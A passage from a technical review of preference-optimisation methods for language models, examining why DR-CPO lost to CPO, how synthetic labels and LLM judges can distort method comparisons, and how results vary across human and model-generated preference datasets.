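One possible explanation for the odd result, which nobody has tested, depends on Lin and colleagues having trained on the ratings without first *centring* them, which means subtracting the average from each one. Their estimated rewards suggest that they did not centre them. The outcome terms for Hong Kong are all about 25, while a regression on centred ratings would predict values around zero for typical texts. But those figures come from the evaluation, and training could have used a different scale.

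DR-CPO as they implemented it follows this gradient:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_0(\tilde X_j)\,\hat g(\tilde X_j)\,\nabla \log P^f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big)\,\nabla \log P^f(X_i)$$

Here $w_0$ is the policy's probability for a generated text divided by the original Llama 2's. If ratings average 70 and the regression predicts about 70 for every text, the left-hand sum raises the probability of all the generated texts, whatever their topic. The differences in the right-hand sum average zero, so it neither raises nor lowers the probability of the Hong Kong texts as a group.

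The reversed model predicts about −70. Training now lowers the probability of the generated texts, and a Hong Kong text rated 70 gets a push of $70 - (-70) = 140$, twice what CPO would give it. The table shows the average push for each policy before importance weighting.

| Policy | Texts generated by Llama 2 | Hong Kong texts |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | +70 |
| DR-CPO | +70 | 0 |
| DR-CPO with reversed model | −70 | +140 |
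| OO-RLHF | +70 | None |
| OO-RLHF with reversed model | −70 | None |

With limited data, these shared pushes don't cancel out, so they affect which policy is selected in training. Swaminathan and Joachims show this with a small example in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. A system receives a number from 1 to 100 and answers with a number in the same range. It scores 2 points if the two match and 1 point otherwise. The records come from an old system that answered at random, so each recorded answer had a probability of 1/100.

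If no number comes up twice in the records, a new policy can repeat every recorded answer. Each sample then has a weight of 100, and the policy's estimated value is at least 100 points, although no policy can earn more than 2. Subtracting 2 from every score, which makes the scores 0 and −1, doesn't help, because a policy that avoids all the recorded answers then has an estimated value of 0, the same as a perfect policy. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*, and found it in all the datasets they examined.

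Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, prove a related result for a simpler way of training language models that doesn't use importance weights. Adding a constant to every reward pulls the policy towards the texts it is learning from, and subtracting a constant pushes it away from them.

On Hong Kong, a pull towards the generated texts would make a policy worse. All the policies had already learned to write arguments for the protesters, so one that drifted back towards the original Llama 2's general prose would lose. This could explain why DR-CPO lost to CPO and did slightly worse than FT, and why the reversed model helped.

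The size of the effect depends on $w_0$, because texts the policy is unlikely to write have little influence on training. If the regression's predictions for generated texts averaged about 70, outcome terms of 25 would imply an average weight of about a third, after whatever Lin and colleagues did to stabilise the values. A weight of that size would have reduced the effect but not eliminated it.

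OO-RLHF fits this explanation less well, because if moving away from general prose helps, the reversed model should have helped OO-RLHF too. One difference is that nothing pushes OO-RLHF towards the Hong Kong texts. When every prediction is negative, its policy can improve its estimate by producing anything that isn't among the generated texts, including nonsense. Le Roux and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained a model on solutions to school mathematics problems, where 60% of the solutions were wrong and had a reward of −1. With ordinary importance weights, 31% of the trained model's reasoning was bad, compared with 12% for the base model. But they had loosened the usual limit on the size of each update. Ordinary importance weights worked well with that limit in place and fewer wrong solutions.

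The Hate Speech results are also hard to explain fully this way. The comments came from forums known for toxic talk, so a shift towards Llama 2's ordinary prose should have made policies less hateful. That might explain DR-CPO's good results, but the same shift would have affected OO-RLHF, and both CPO and DR-CPO beat it. The average rating may therefore have contributed to the reversal, but it can't account for all the results.

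Centring the responses would test the idea, because both the normal and the reversed regression would then make predictions around zero. If DR-CPO then matched CPO on Hong Kong, the average rating would have been the problem, and the artificial text would have had little to do with it. If CPO still did better, the regression's mistakes about particular texts would be the more likely cause. Centring might also reduce CPO's advantage over FT, since part of that advantage may come from raising the probability of all the Hong Kong texts, which amounts to extra fine-tuning.

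One centred run might not be enough, because the average isn't always the best number to subtract. Le Roux and colleagues used rewards of 1 and −1, and one of their datasets had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so its average reward was zero. On that dataset, their method worked best when they subtracted roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Swaminathan and Joachims propose avoiding this choice by dividing the weighted sum of responses by the sum of the weights. Adding a constant to every response then raises every policy's estimate by the same amount, so it can't change which policy has the best estimate.

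### Could a poor outcome model add that much noise?

Lin and colleagues partly blamed noise from a poor outcome model, but their variance formula alone doesn't imply that. In the earlier example, even predicting 60 for every text removed most of CPO's variance. With unlimited generated texts, random prediction errors would need a standard deviation of more than 42 points for CPO to be more precise.

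According to the first version of the paper, DR-CPO should have the lower variance when the generated texts greatly outnumber the dataset's texts and the outcome model predicts better than a constant. But the inequality given as an example of the second condition only requires the model's squared error to be smaller than the squared average response. If a text's true average response is 65, a constant prediction of 70 satisfies the inequality, since its squared error is 25 and the squared average is 4,225.

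A standard baseline correction subtracts the constant from each response and then adds it back exactly. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that this leaves the estimate unbiased.

DR-CPO adds the constant back through generated texts weighted by $w_0$, which is where noise can enter. If the outcome model predicts $\mu$ for every text, the outcome term is $\mu$ times the average of those weights, which is only exactly $\mu$ if they happen to average one. Under the example's assumptions, with $v$ for the variance of the weights on the dataset's texts and $v_0$ for the variance of the weights on generated texts, the constant reduces noise only if

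$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{v_0}{v}$$

At the start of training, $v$ is small. The policy and the model that estimates the texts' probabilities are both copies of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the same texts, so the weights are close to one and CPO has little noise to remove. But $v_0$ may be very large, because it compares a policy that specialises in Hong Kong with a model that doesn't. If so, even ten or a hundred generated texts for every real one might be too few.

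So DR-CPO could have been noisier than CPO, but it would have been nearly as noisy with a perfect outcome model, whose predictions would also have been around 70. The artificial text may still have contributed, though in a different way from the one Lin and colleagues had in mind. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages, repeated in thousands of combinations, probably moves a model further from its original writing than fine-tuning on varied comments does, and the weights become more extreme the further it moves.

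### How much can GPT-4's choices show?

All these explanations concern differences of a few percentage points in GPT-4's judgements. To check those judgements, Lin and colleagues recruited 30 people through the research platform Prolific. They showed participants 200 pairs of texts from the Hong Kong comparisons, in batches of 20 to avoid fatigue, and collected about three choices per pair.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judges agree as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.170 between people, 0.219 between people and GPT-4, and 0.192 between GPT-4 and the human majority on each pair. If judges pick either text about equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so two people agreed on about 58.5% of pairs and GPT-4 agreed with a person on about 61%.

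Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for human judges. It agreed with people at least as well as they agreed with one another, but that is a weak standard, and the check didn't cover Hate Speech.

What low agreement does to a win rate depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Suppose one text in each pair really is more convincing, and every judge has a fixed chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The kappas then imply that a person is right about 71% of the time and GPT-4 about 77%. If a method writes the more convincing text in a share $q$ of pairs, its expected win rate is

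$$0.5 + 0.53\,(q - 0.5)$$

Random mistakes therefore pull win rates towards 50%. CPO's observed win rate of 55.9% over DR-CPO would mean that CPO wrote the better text in about 61% of pairs. With 2,000 comparisons, a method would have to write the better text in about 54% of pairs to show a reliable difference. With the 600 comparisons in the experiment with reversed ratings, it would have to do so in about 57.5%. A real advantage could easily go unnoticed, but such mistakes wouldn't create a false one.

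Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem. CPO won 1,118 of its 2,000 comparisons with DR-CPO, so changing 118 of GPT-4's decisions would have produced a tie. If GPT-4 agreed with people as often as it did in the human check, it would disagree with an individual person on about 780 of the 2,000 pairs. A slight preference for texts that closely resemble the original Hong Kong passages could decide the result on its own, even if readers found those texts no more persuasive. The pushes described above would make CPO's texts more like the passages and DR-CPO's less like them.

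### What survives of the explanation

There is good evidence that the Hong Kong ratings were hard to predict. Lin and colleagues observed this directly, and reversing OO-RLHF's outcome model had only a weak effect, which is consistent with their observation. The similarity of the texts probably contributed, but noisy opinions and a small sample would have made prediction difficult even with texts written entirely by people. The results don't show that the program was the cause.

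The claim that DR-CPO lost to CPO because of poor predictions is much less secure. It is hard to reconcile with the DR-CPO policy that improved when its outcome model's predictions were backwards. The average rating and the weights on generated texts could also each have hurt DR-CPO, even with accurate predictions. If Lin and colleagues centred their ratings before training, the argument about the average rating fails, and the improvement with the reversed model is either due to chance or still unexplained.

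## When does synthetic data make the outcome model too easy to learn?

The Hong Kong ratings were hard to predict partly because readers of the same text differed by about 28 points. Scores from a formula don't have this variation, so an outcome model that can imitate the formula soon predicts them almost perfectly. A method that relies on the model can then look better than it would with human readers.

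### The same reminders with two sets of labels

Suppose the library's reminders vary in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they contain thanks, name the book or mention a fine. Each feature appears in half of the reminders, independently of the others. A program labels a reminder 1 if it contains thanks and 0 if it doesn't. Borrowers label the same reminders and also favour thanks, but each borrower's label differs from the program's a third of the time.

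The outcome model selects the one feature that best matches the labels. Thanks match the program's labels every time, and after ten reminders there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 19 irrelevant features has also matched every time. Thanks match the borrowers' labels only two-thirds of the time, which raises the chance that at least one irrelevant feature has done as well or better after ten reminders to 84%. The library needs roughly 170 of the borrowers' labels to reduce that risk to 2%.

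Even a perfect outcome model reduces the variance of the estimate less with the borrowers' labels. The table shows this variance multiplied by the number of samples, calculated for both sets with Lin and colleagues' variance formula. The calculation assumes a very large number of generated texts, and importance weights that have a mean and variance of 1 and are unrelated to the responses.

| Method | Program's labels | Borrowers' labels |
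|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DR-CPO, always predicting 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DR-CPO, perfect outcome model | 0 | 0.44 |

The perfect model removes all of the error on the program's labels, but does only 11% better than a constant prediction on the borrowers' labels. Noise makes the task harder for CPO too, because thanks now raise the average label by a third of a point instead of a whole point. But an experimenter with only the program's labels would greatly overestimate how much an outcome model helps with these borrowers.

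The program's rule is also easy to learn because it depends on a single feature. Real borrowers may care about tone, length and whether the book is overdue, and may disagree about which matters most. Randomly reversing a third of the program's labels would imitate their inconsistency, but not the variety of features they consider. Labels without noise can still be hard to learn. For example, few outcome models would discover a rule that favoured reminders with an even number of letters.

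### Models in place of readers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model instead of readers to study *over-optimisation*. This happens when a policy's predicted score keeps rising after its true score has started to fall, as when the library's policy padded its reminders. Measuring the fall with people would take many labels, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

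One way to optimise against a proxy is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the score peaks at 1 when the proxy chooses from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.66 when it chooses from 60,000. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$ fitted better.

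The gold model's labels were probably easier to learn than people's. They contained no noise, because Gao and colleagues found that drawing labels at random made the results noisier. The gold and proxy models also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have been prone to similar mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that the simulation might not carry over to real settings because reward models are correlated. The simulation also leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people want. With human labels, over-optimisation could therefore begin sooner than it did in their simulation.

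Still, the task wasn't trivial. Proxies that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews using a simpler substitute for readers, a sentiment classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to be positive. They used it to compare pairs of review continuations from GPT-2 Large and labelled the more positive one in each pair as the preferred answer. They also used the classifier to score the trained policies.

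Easy labels do not always favour methods with a separate outcome model. DPO outperformed PPO even when PPO used the true reward, which here means the classifier's own scores. With those scores, PPO did not have to learn what counts as a good review, and both methods had the same objective, so PPO probably optimised it less well. DPO also benefits from clean labels, because it fits its implicit score to them.

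Later papers kept the test but changed the details. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO, gives a negative text a score of 1 minus the classifier's probability that it is negative, and a positive text a score of 1 plus the probability that it is positive. A text with a 51% probability of being negative therefore scores 0.49, while one with a 51% probability of being positive scores 1.51. That gap is about twice the gap between a barely positive text and a certainly positive one. The formula therefore creates a sharper divide between negative and positive texts than readers may see.

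*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) also treats a sentiment classifier's scores as the ground truth, so this test needs no language model judge. In all these versions, a policy that finds phrases the classifier scores too highly gets full credit for them.

### Adding disagreement to simulated labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to make simulated labels as variable as human ones. They first asked GPT-4 to compare answers using a single prompt. It agreed with people 65% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66%). But its labels varied less than human judgements, and Dubois and colleagues found that this could lead to qualitatively different conclusions about methods, especially about over-optimisation.

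They therefore created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the prompt and its examples. They also reversed a quarter of the training labels at random, which reduces agreement between two annotators who would otherwise always agree to 62.5%. With these noisier labels, the simulation reproduced the over-optimisation that occurs with human feedback.

Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation even without noise. Their proxy reward models were smaller than the gold model and couldn't imitate it perfectly, and the policies were optimised very hard against these proxies. But noise gives a reward model more errors for a policy to exploit, so leaving it out can make strong optimisation seem safer than it is.

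Dubois and colleagues tested the simulation as a whole by training and judging models with simulated annotators, then doing the same with people, using 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The two rankings of eleven methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the order is identical. The correlation was 0.94 without the models that the team hadn't trained, for which only the judges differed.

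This is good evidence that simulated annotators can be used to distinguish strong methods from weak ones, but weaker evidence that they can be used to rank methods that perform similarly. In a ranking of eleven methods, two separate pairs of neighbours can swap places and the correlation is still 0.98. CPO and DR-CPO, which were only a few points apart in Lin and colleagues' tests, could easily be such a pair.

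AlpacaFarm also suggests that simple tests had made some methods look too good. PPO raised a model's win rate against OpenAI's older Davinci003 from 44% to 55%, while other methods that had done well on simpler tasks did worse than PPO.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They compared noiseless labels with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the answer with the higher gold score is more likely to be preferred, but not certain to be. Sampling the labels reversed 33.6% of the 300,000, about the same share as in the library example.

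With both noiseless and noisy labels, the best gold score a policy could reach rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. For best-of-n sampling with the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99% of the variation in the noiseless results and 95% in the noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels need more data before the pattern becomes clear.

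Noise may not change how the returns to more data diminish, but it could still do harm, because a curve can fit well even if every policy on it is worse. Aouad and colleagues didn't test the pattern with human preferences.

The two papers simulate different kinds of noise. Bradley–Terry noise mostly affects close pairs, so an excellent answer rarely loses to a terrible one. AlpacaFarm's random reversals affect all pairs equally, although its 13 annotators also differ somewhat in taste. Neither kind of random noise can represent a group of readers who consistently want something different, such as the medical experts who liked jargon in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example.

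### Real texts with simulated responses

Researchers who estimate how wording affects readers have a similar problem, because they rarely know the true effect without an experiment. Many therefore test their methods on *semi-synthetic* data, which pairs human-written texts with responses generated by a formula.

Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, took real Amazon reviews of music and simulated whether shoppers would click on the product. The probability of a click was

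$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma\big(\beta_c(\pi(C) - \beta_o) + \beta_t T + \varepsilon\big)$$

Here $T$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, $C$ records whether the product is a CD, and $\pi(C)$ is the share of reviews that are positive for that product type. The random term $\varepsilon$ adds noise in some settings. Pryzant and colleagues chose $\beta_t$ to set the effect of a positive review and $\beta_c$ to set how much product type distorts a simple comparison. The term $\beta_o$ is a fixed offset.

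In one setting, a positive review raised the chance of a click by 9.9 percentage points. Comparing clicks on reviews with and without words from a list of positive terms gave an estimate of 6.8 points, and the team's method, TextCause, gave 9.4. Across eight settings, TextCause was off by an average of 0.4 points and the simple comparison by 3.6.

These simulated clicks vary by chance, but the wording of a review affects them only through its positivity, which is usually easy to detect. Pryzant and colleagues made positivity even easier to detect by counting five-star reviews as positive and one- and two-star reviews as negative, and leaving out the rest. Real shoppers might also care whether a reviewer sounds trustworthy or mentions a scratched disc, and an outcome model would have to learn that too.

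In their review *Text and Causal Inference*, Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) warn that researchers may unintentionally build simulations around features they know their method will recover. They worry more about this with purely synthetic data, because its makers have many choices and supply everything it contains. They propose a competition in which one group creates the data and others test their methods without knowing how it was made.

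Authors can reduce the risk by including cases that their own method handles badly. Pryzant and colleagues included a setting where the true effect was −15.0 points and the estimate from their method, TextCause, was 0.5. They also found that all the methods they tested quickly became unreliable when the labels for positive reviews were less than 80% accurate.

In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) simulated the texts as well. Their motivating example is a study of whether vitamin D deficiency causes a complication of pregnancy. A patient's social position may affect both, but may show up only in the doctor's notes. They generated texts that reflected such a hidden fact, in data where the true causal effect was 0.1. Ignoring the hidden fact gave an estimate of −0.1, an error of 0.2.

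They tested four methods on several kinds of text. The simplest text had 16 words chosen from a vocabulary of 16, and the most realistic came from a small version of the language model GPT-2. The table gives each method's average error in the setting where the hidden fact most strongly influenced the words.

| Method | 16-word vocabulary | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match patients whose notes cover similar topics | 0.01 | 0.16 |
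| Match patients with a similar estimated chance of deficiency | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Weight patients by their estimated chance of deficiency | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Infer the hidden fact and correct for classification errors | 0.00 | 0.01 |

All four methods look reliable on the simplest texts, but only the last one does on the GPT-2 texts, and it needs extra data in which the hidden fact is known. The hidden fact was also easier to detect in the simplest texts, where a basic classifier could identify it every time, compared with 79% of the time in the GPT-2 setting.

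Wood-Doughty and colleagues consider a simulation unrealistic if a classifier can reach 99% accuracy. A similar check applies to preference data. The model fine-tuned to predict Reddit users' preferences in SHP was far less accurate than that, so simulated preferences that a similar model could predict 99% of the time would be a poor substitute for Reddit votes.

Realistic accuracy isn't enough to make a simulation a good test. On the simplest texts, a more accurate classifier tended to give the weighting method a smaller error (correlation −0.43), but on the GPT-2 texts there was almost no relationship (0.01). Likewise, a more accurate outcome model doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

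### Judges related to the training data

Suppose a language model labels the library's reminders and rates those that open with "We hope you are well" higher than the rest. The outcome model learns this preference, and the policy begins every reminder with the phrase. If a judge from the same model family also rates the phrase highly, the method that fitted the labels most closely scores best, even if borrowers find the phrase tiresome.

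In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the training texts. They count two models as related if they are the same model, if one was developed from the other or its outputs, or if they belong to the same family. They use the term "preference leakage" for cases where this relationship inflates the judge's scores.

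In Li and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the smaller model Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions without instruction training, in case that training had already included another model's answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions.

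Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student that learned from model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

For example, if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. The table gives the results.

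| Student | Pair of models | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 28.7% means that each judge picks its own student about 64% of the time. That is much further from 50% than any win rate in Lin and colleagues' comparisons of methods, where the highest was 56%.

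GPT-4o and Llama may still be unfair judges despite their leakage scores near zero. If both favoured the same style, each student would get the same win rate from both, and the leakage score would be zero even if people disliked that style. A judge with a high score may also be responding to more than superficial habits. Gemini might rate short answers highly for good reasons, write short answers itself, and favour a student that learned to do so. But its ratings would still be a poor measure of how much other readers like short answers.

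Li and colleagues also mixed one model's answers with human-written ones, or with answers from many other models. Leakage grew with the first model's share of the training data. Among students of different sizes, the smallest showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may mainly learn features that recur often, such as formatting.

Their main experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, with no preference labels. The same problem could arise if the labeller and the judge are related, as in AlpacaFarm, where the same simulated annotators labelled the data and judged the results. AlpacaFarm therefore needed its comparison with human training data and human judges, which showed that the rankings didn't just reflect the simulated annotators' preferences. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people gave all the responses and GPT-4 only judged the results, so a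 link between labeller and judge can't explain why CPO and DR-CPO swapped ranks.

### What simulations make possible

After testing their methods on simulated clicks, Pryzant and colleagues used real complaints about financial products to study whether polite complaints get faster responses. Depending on the method, the estimated increase in the chance of a timely response ranged from 3.0 to 10.3 percentage points. Unlike with the simulated clicks, they couldn't check which estimate was closest to the truth. Wood-Doughty and colleagues argue that researchers should try methods on simulated data first for this reason, although success there doesn't guarantee success on real data.

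Simulations are cheap and easy to repeat. Dubois and colleagues paid about $6 for 1,000 simulated comparisons and estimate that human ones would have cost 50 times as much. Pryzant and colleagues ran each experiment with 100 random seeds, so they could separate a method's usual performance from luck.

Experimenters can also change one thing at a time. When Aouad and colleagues added noise, they kept the initial model, the order of the comparisons and the test answers the same, so any difference in the results came from the labels. Lin and colleagues' two datasets differed in too many ways to allow such a comparison.

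Easy labels tend to favour methods with an outcome model, so a simulation can be more informative when such a method loses than when it wins. PPO's loss on the film reviews is useful evidence because its reward model was perfect by design. Experimenters could test DR-CPO in the same way by scoring the Hong Kong texts with a formula and using that formula as the outcome model. If CPO still beat DR-CPO, inaccurate predictions could not explain the result.

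## Do the results change from one kind of dataset to another?

Changing the dataset may raise or lower every method's performance without changing which one is best. It may also reverse the ranking of two methods, as it did for CPO and DR-CPO in Lin and colleagues' tests. Showing a change in ranking requires at least two methods and two datasets, whereas one method is enough to show a change in performance.

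Plenty of evidence shows that the source of the data affects performance, but there is little direct evidence that it reverses rankings. Rankings do reverse between human and model-made data in two of the comparisons described below, but both results appear in appendices without error bars, and neither comparison isolates the data source as the cause.

### Human and synthetic data at the same price

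Banerjee and colleagues asked whether someone with a fixed budget should pay people for preference data or pay for the computing time to generate it. They generated synthetic pairs with the persona-based pipeline described earlier, using the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to write and the larger Qwen 3 32B to vote. For summarisation, Tulu 3 wrote a Reddit-style post and two summaries.

88% of the votes on summarisation matched the majority for their pair, a slightly lower share than on helpfulness. Filters removed about half of the raw texts, partly because Tulu 3 often produced the same few templates whatever the persona.

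The team trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In each run, they fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and then applied DPO to the preference pairs. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to compare the trained model's outputs with the preferred answers in the HH and TL;DR test sets, with 2,048 prompts per task. Human comparisons cost much more than synthetic ones, so the same budget buys far fewer of them.

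| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

On helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as every human dataset at each budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars, and spending more could make results worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

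HelpSteer3 was the best of the human datasets, but with budgets up to $1,000, models trained on it performed close to their untrained level. At $13,000, Llama and Qwen performed better than they had with the best synthetic data, but Olmo still performed worse.

On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons from TL;DR, against 72% for its best synthetic run. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and it needed about 6,000 pairs to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it.

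Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% spent on human data, never gave a better average result than the better of the two sources alone. On summarisation, Llama models trained on the mixed data won only 52% to 56% of comparisons.

These results largely reflect the price of the data. Pair for pair, HelpSteer3 was better for Llama and Qwen: 10,000 of its pairs improved them more than any number of synthetic pairs up to 98,000. On summarisation, synthetic data seems to have been better as well as cheaper. Llama's win rate declined beyond the $300 budget, so its best result came from at most about 15,500 synthetic pairs.

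Human datasets also differed greatly. Models trained on SHP did worse than untrained ones in all three model families. Restricting SHP to four forums, one pair per post and pairs with a clear difference in score did not close the gap. Banerjee and colleagues blame the noise in Reddit votes and the difference between how forum comments and chatbot replies read. In the main text, they place HH between SHP and HelpSteer3, although the test prompts also came from HH. In an appendix, they describe HH as used only for testing, so that result is uncertain.

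The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who judged the texts. The synthetic conversations imitated HH in format and length, which gave them an advantage on a test built from HH. HelpSteer3's samples, by contrast, average 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 for HH. Tulu 3 had already learned to follow instructions, so a base model could improve by copying its answers, whatever the labels were. The reported win rates are for models after both fine-tuning and DPO, so they don't measure how much the preferences added.

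The judge is another limitation. Two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each of these figures could be off by more than ten percentage points.

The judge was also instructed to treat padding, repetition and stray text in summaries as serious faults. This may have helped the models trained on synthetic data, which wrote 92 tokens on average, compared with 213 for those trained on TL;DR. The labeller and the judge came from different model families, which at least reduces the risk of preference leakage.

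### The same method on five public datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* also uses only DPO, but compares existing datasets at their full size. The researchers kept the training settings fixed and tested the models on 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with Llama's results on a coding test (HumanEval) and school science questions (ARC-Challenge).

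| Preference data | Llama, average | Qwen, average | Llama, coding | Llama, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 |

TuluDPO gave both models their best average score, but the best dataset depends on the test. Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best coding results but lowered Llama's score on the science questions by ten points.

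HelpSteer, which humans labelled, did worse than UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4's labels are better, because HelpSteer is also smaller and has poorer prompts. A language model rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts as average or worse, and more than three-quarters of UltraFeedback's as good or excellent.

*When Data is the Algorithm* finds that it matters how well the prompts are written and whether the preferred answer is the better one. Pairs with the worse answer marked as preferred were common, and training on them made the models worse. Filtering on either property alone was not enough, so the researchers used both, along with the type of task, to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but models trained on it did better on the main benchmarks.

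A dataset's quality can change a method's results a good deal, even when the source of the data (people or models) stays the same. Readers who compare one human-written dataset with one synthetic dataset can easily mistake a difference in quality for an effect of the source.

### Do the same methods stay ahead?

Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, some labelled by people and others by GPT-4. PPO did better on all five, which is evidence that rankings of methods are stable across the two kinds of dataset.

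Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, came closer to isolating the effect of the labels. They used 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For each pair of answers, the dataset contains both the visitor's choice and GPT-4 Turbo's. Both sets of labels apply to the same texts, so any difference in the results beyond chance has to come from the labels.

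They trained the model Zephyr 7B with DPO and with *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), a variant meant to stop a model from fitting its training preferences too closely. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, while IPO targets a gap of a fixed size. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zephyr scored 6.75 before this training. They repeated the experiment with UltraFeedback and SHP, and with smaller shares of each dataset. Each cell below gives DPO's score, then IPO's.

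| Share of data | Arena, GPT-4 Turbo's labels | Arena, visitors' labels | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.99 / 5.13 | 6.72 / 5.48 | 7.23 / 6.81 | 6.44 / 6.20 |
| 75% | 6.76 / 5.74 | 6.54 / 6.30 | 7.42 / 5.85 | 6.44 / 6.47 |
| 50% | 6.88 / 6.77 | 6.90 / 6.69 | 7.31 / 6.76 | 6.24 / 6.47 |
| 25% | 6.79 / 6.95 | 6.82 / 6.93 | 7.38 / 6.34 | 6.12 / 6.42 |

On the Arena conversations, at each dataset size, the same method performed best whether people or GPT-4 Turbo labelled the data. The best method did change with the amount of data, with IPO ahead on the smallest share.

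DPO beat IPO at every size on UltraFeedback, but IPO beat DPO at three of the four sizes on SHP. However, these runs all used the default value of $\beta$. On the Arena data with visitors' labels, tuning $\beta$ raised IPO from 5.48 to 7.11 and DPO from 6.72 to 7.18. With tuned settings, DPO led at every size on that data. IPO's largest lead on SHP was only 0.30 points, so tuning could easily have changed the order there too.

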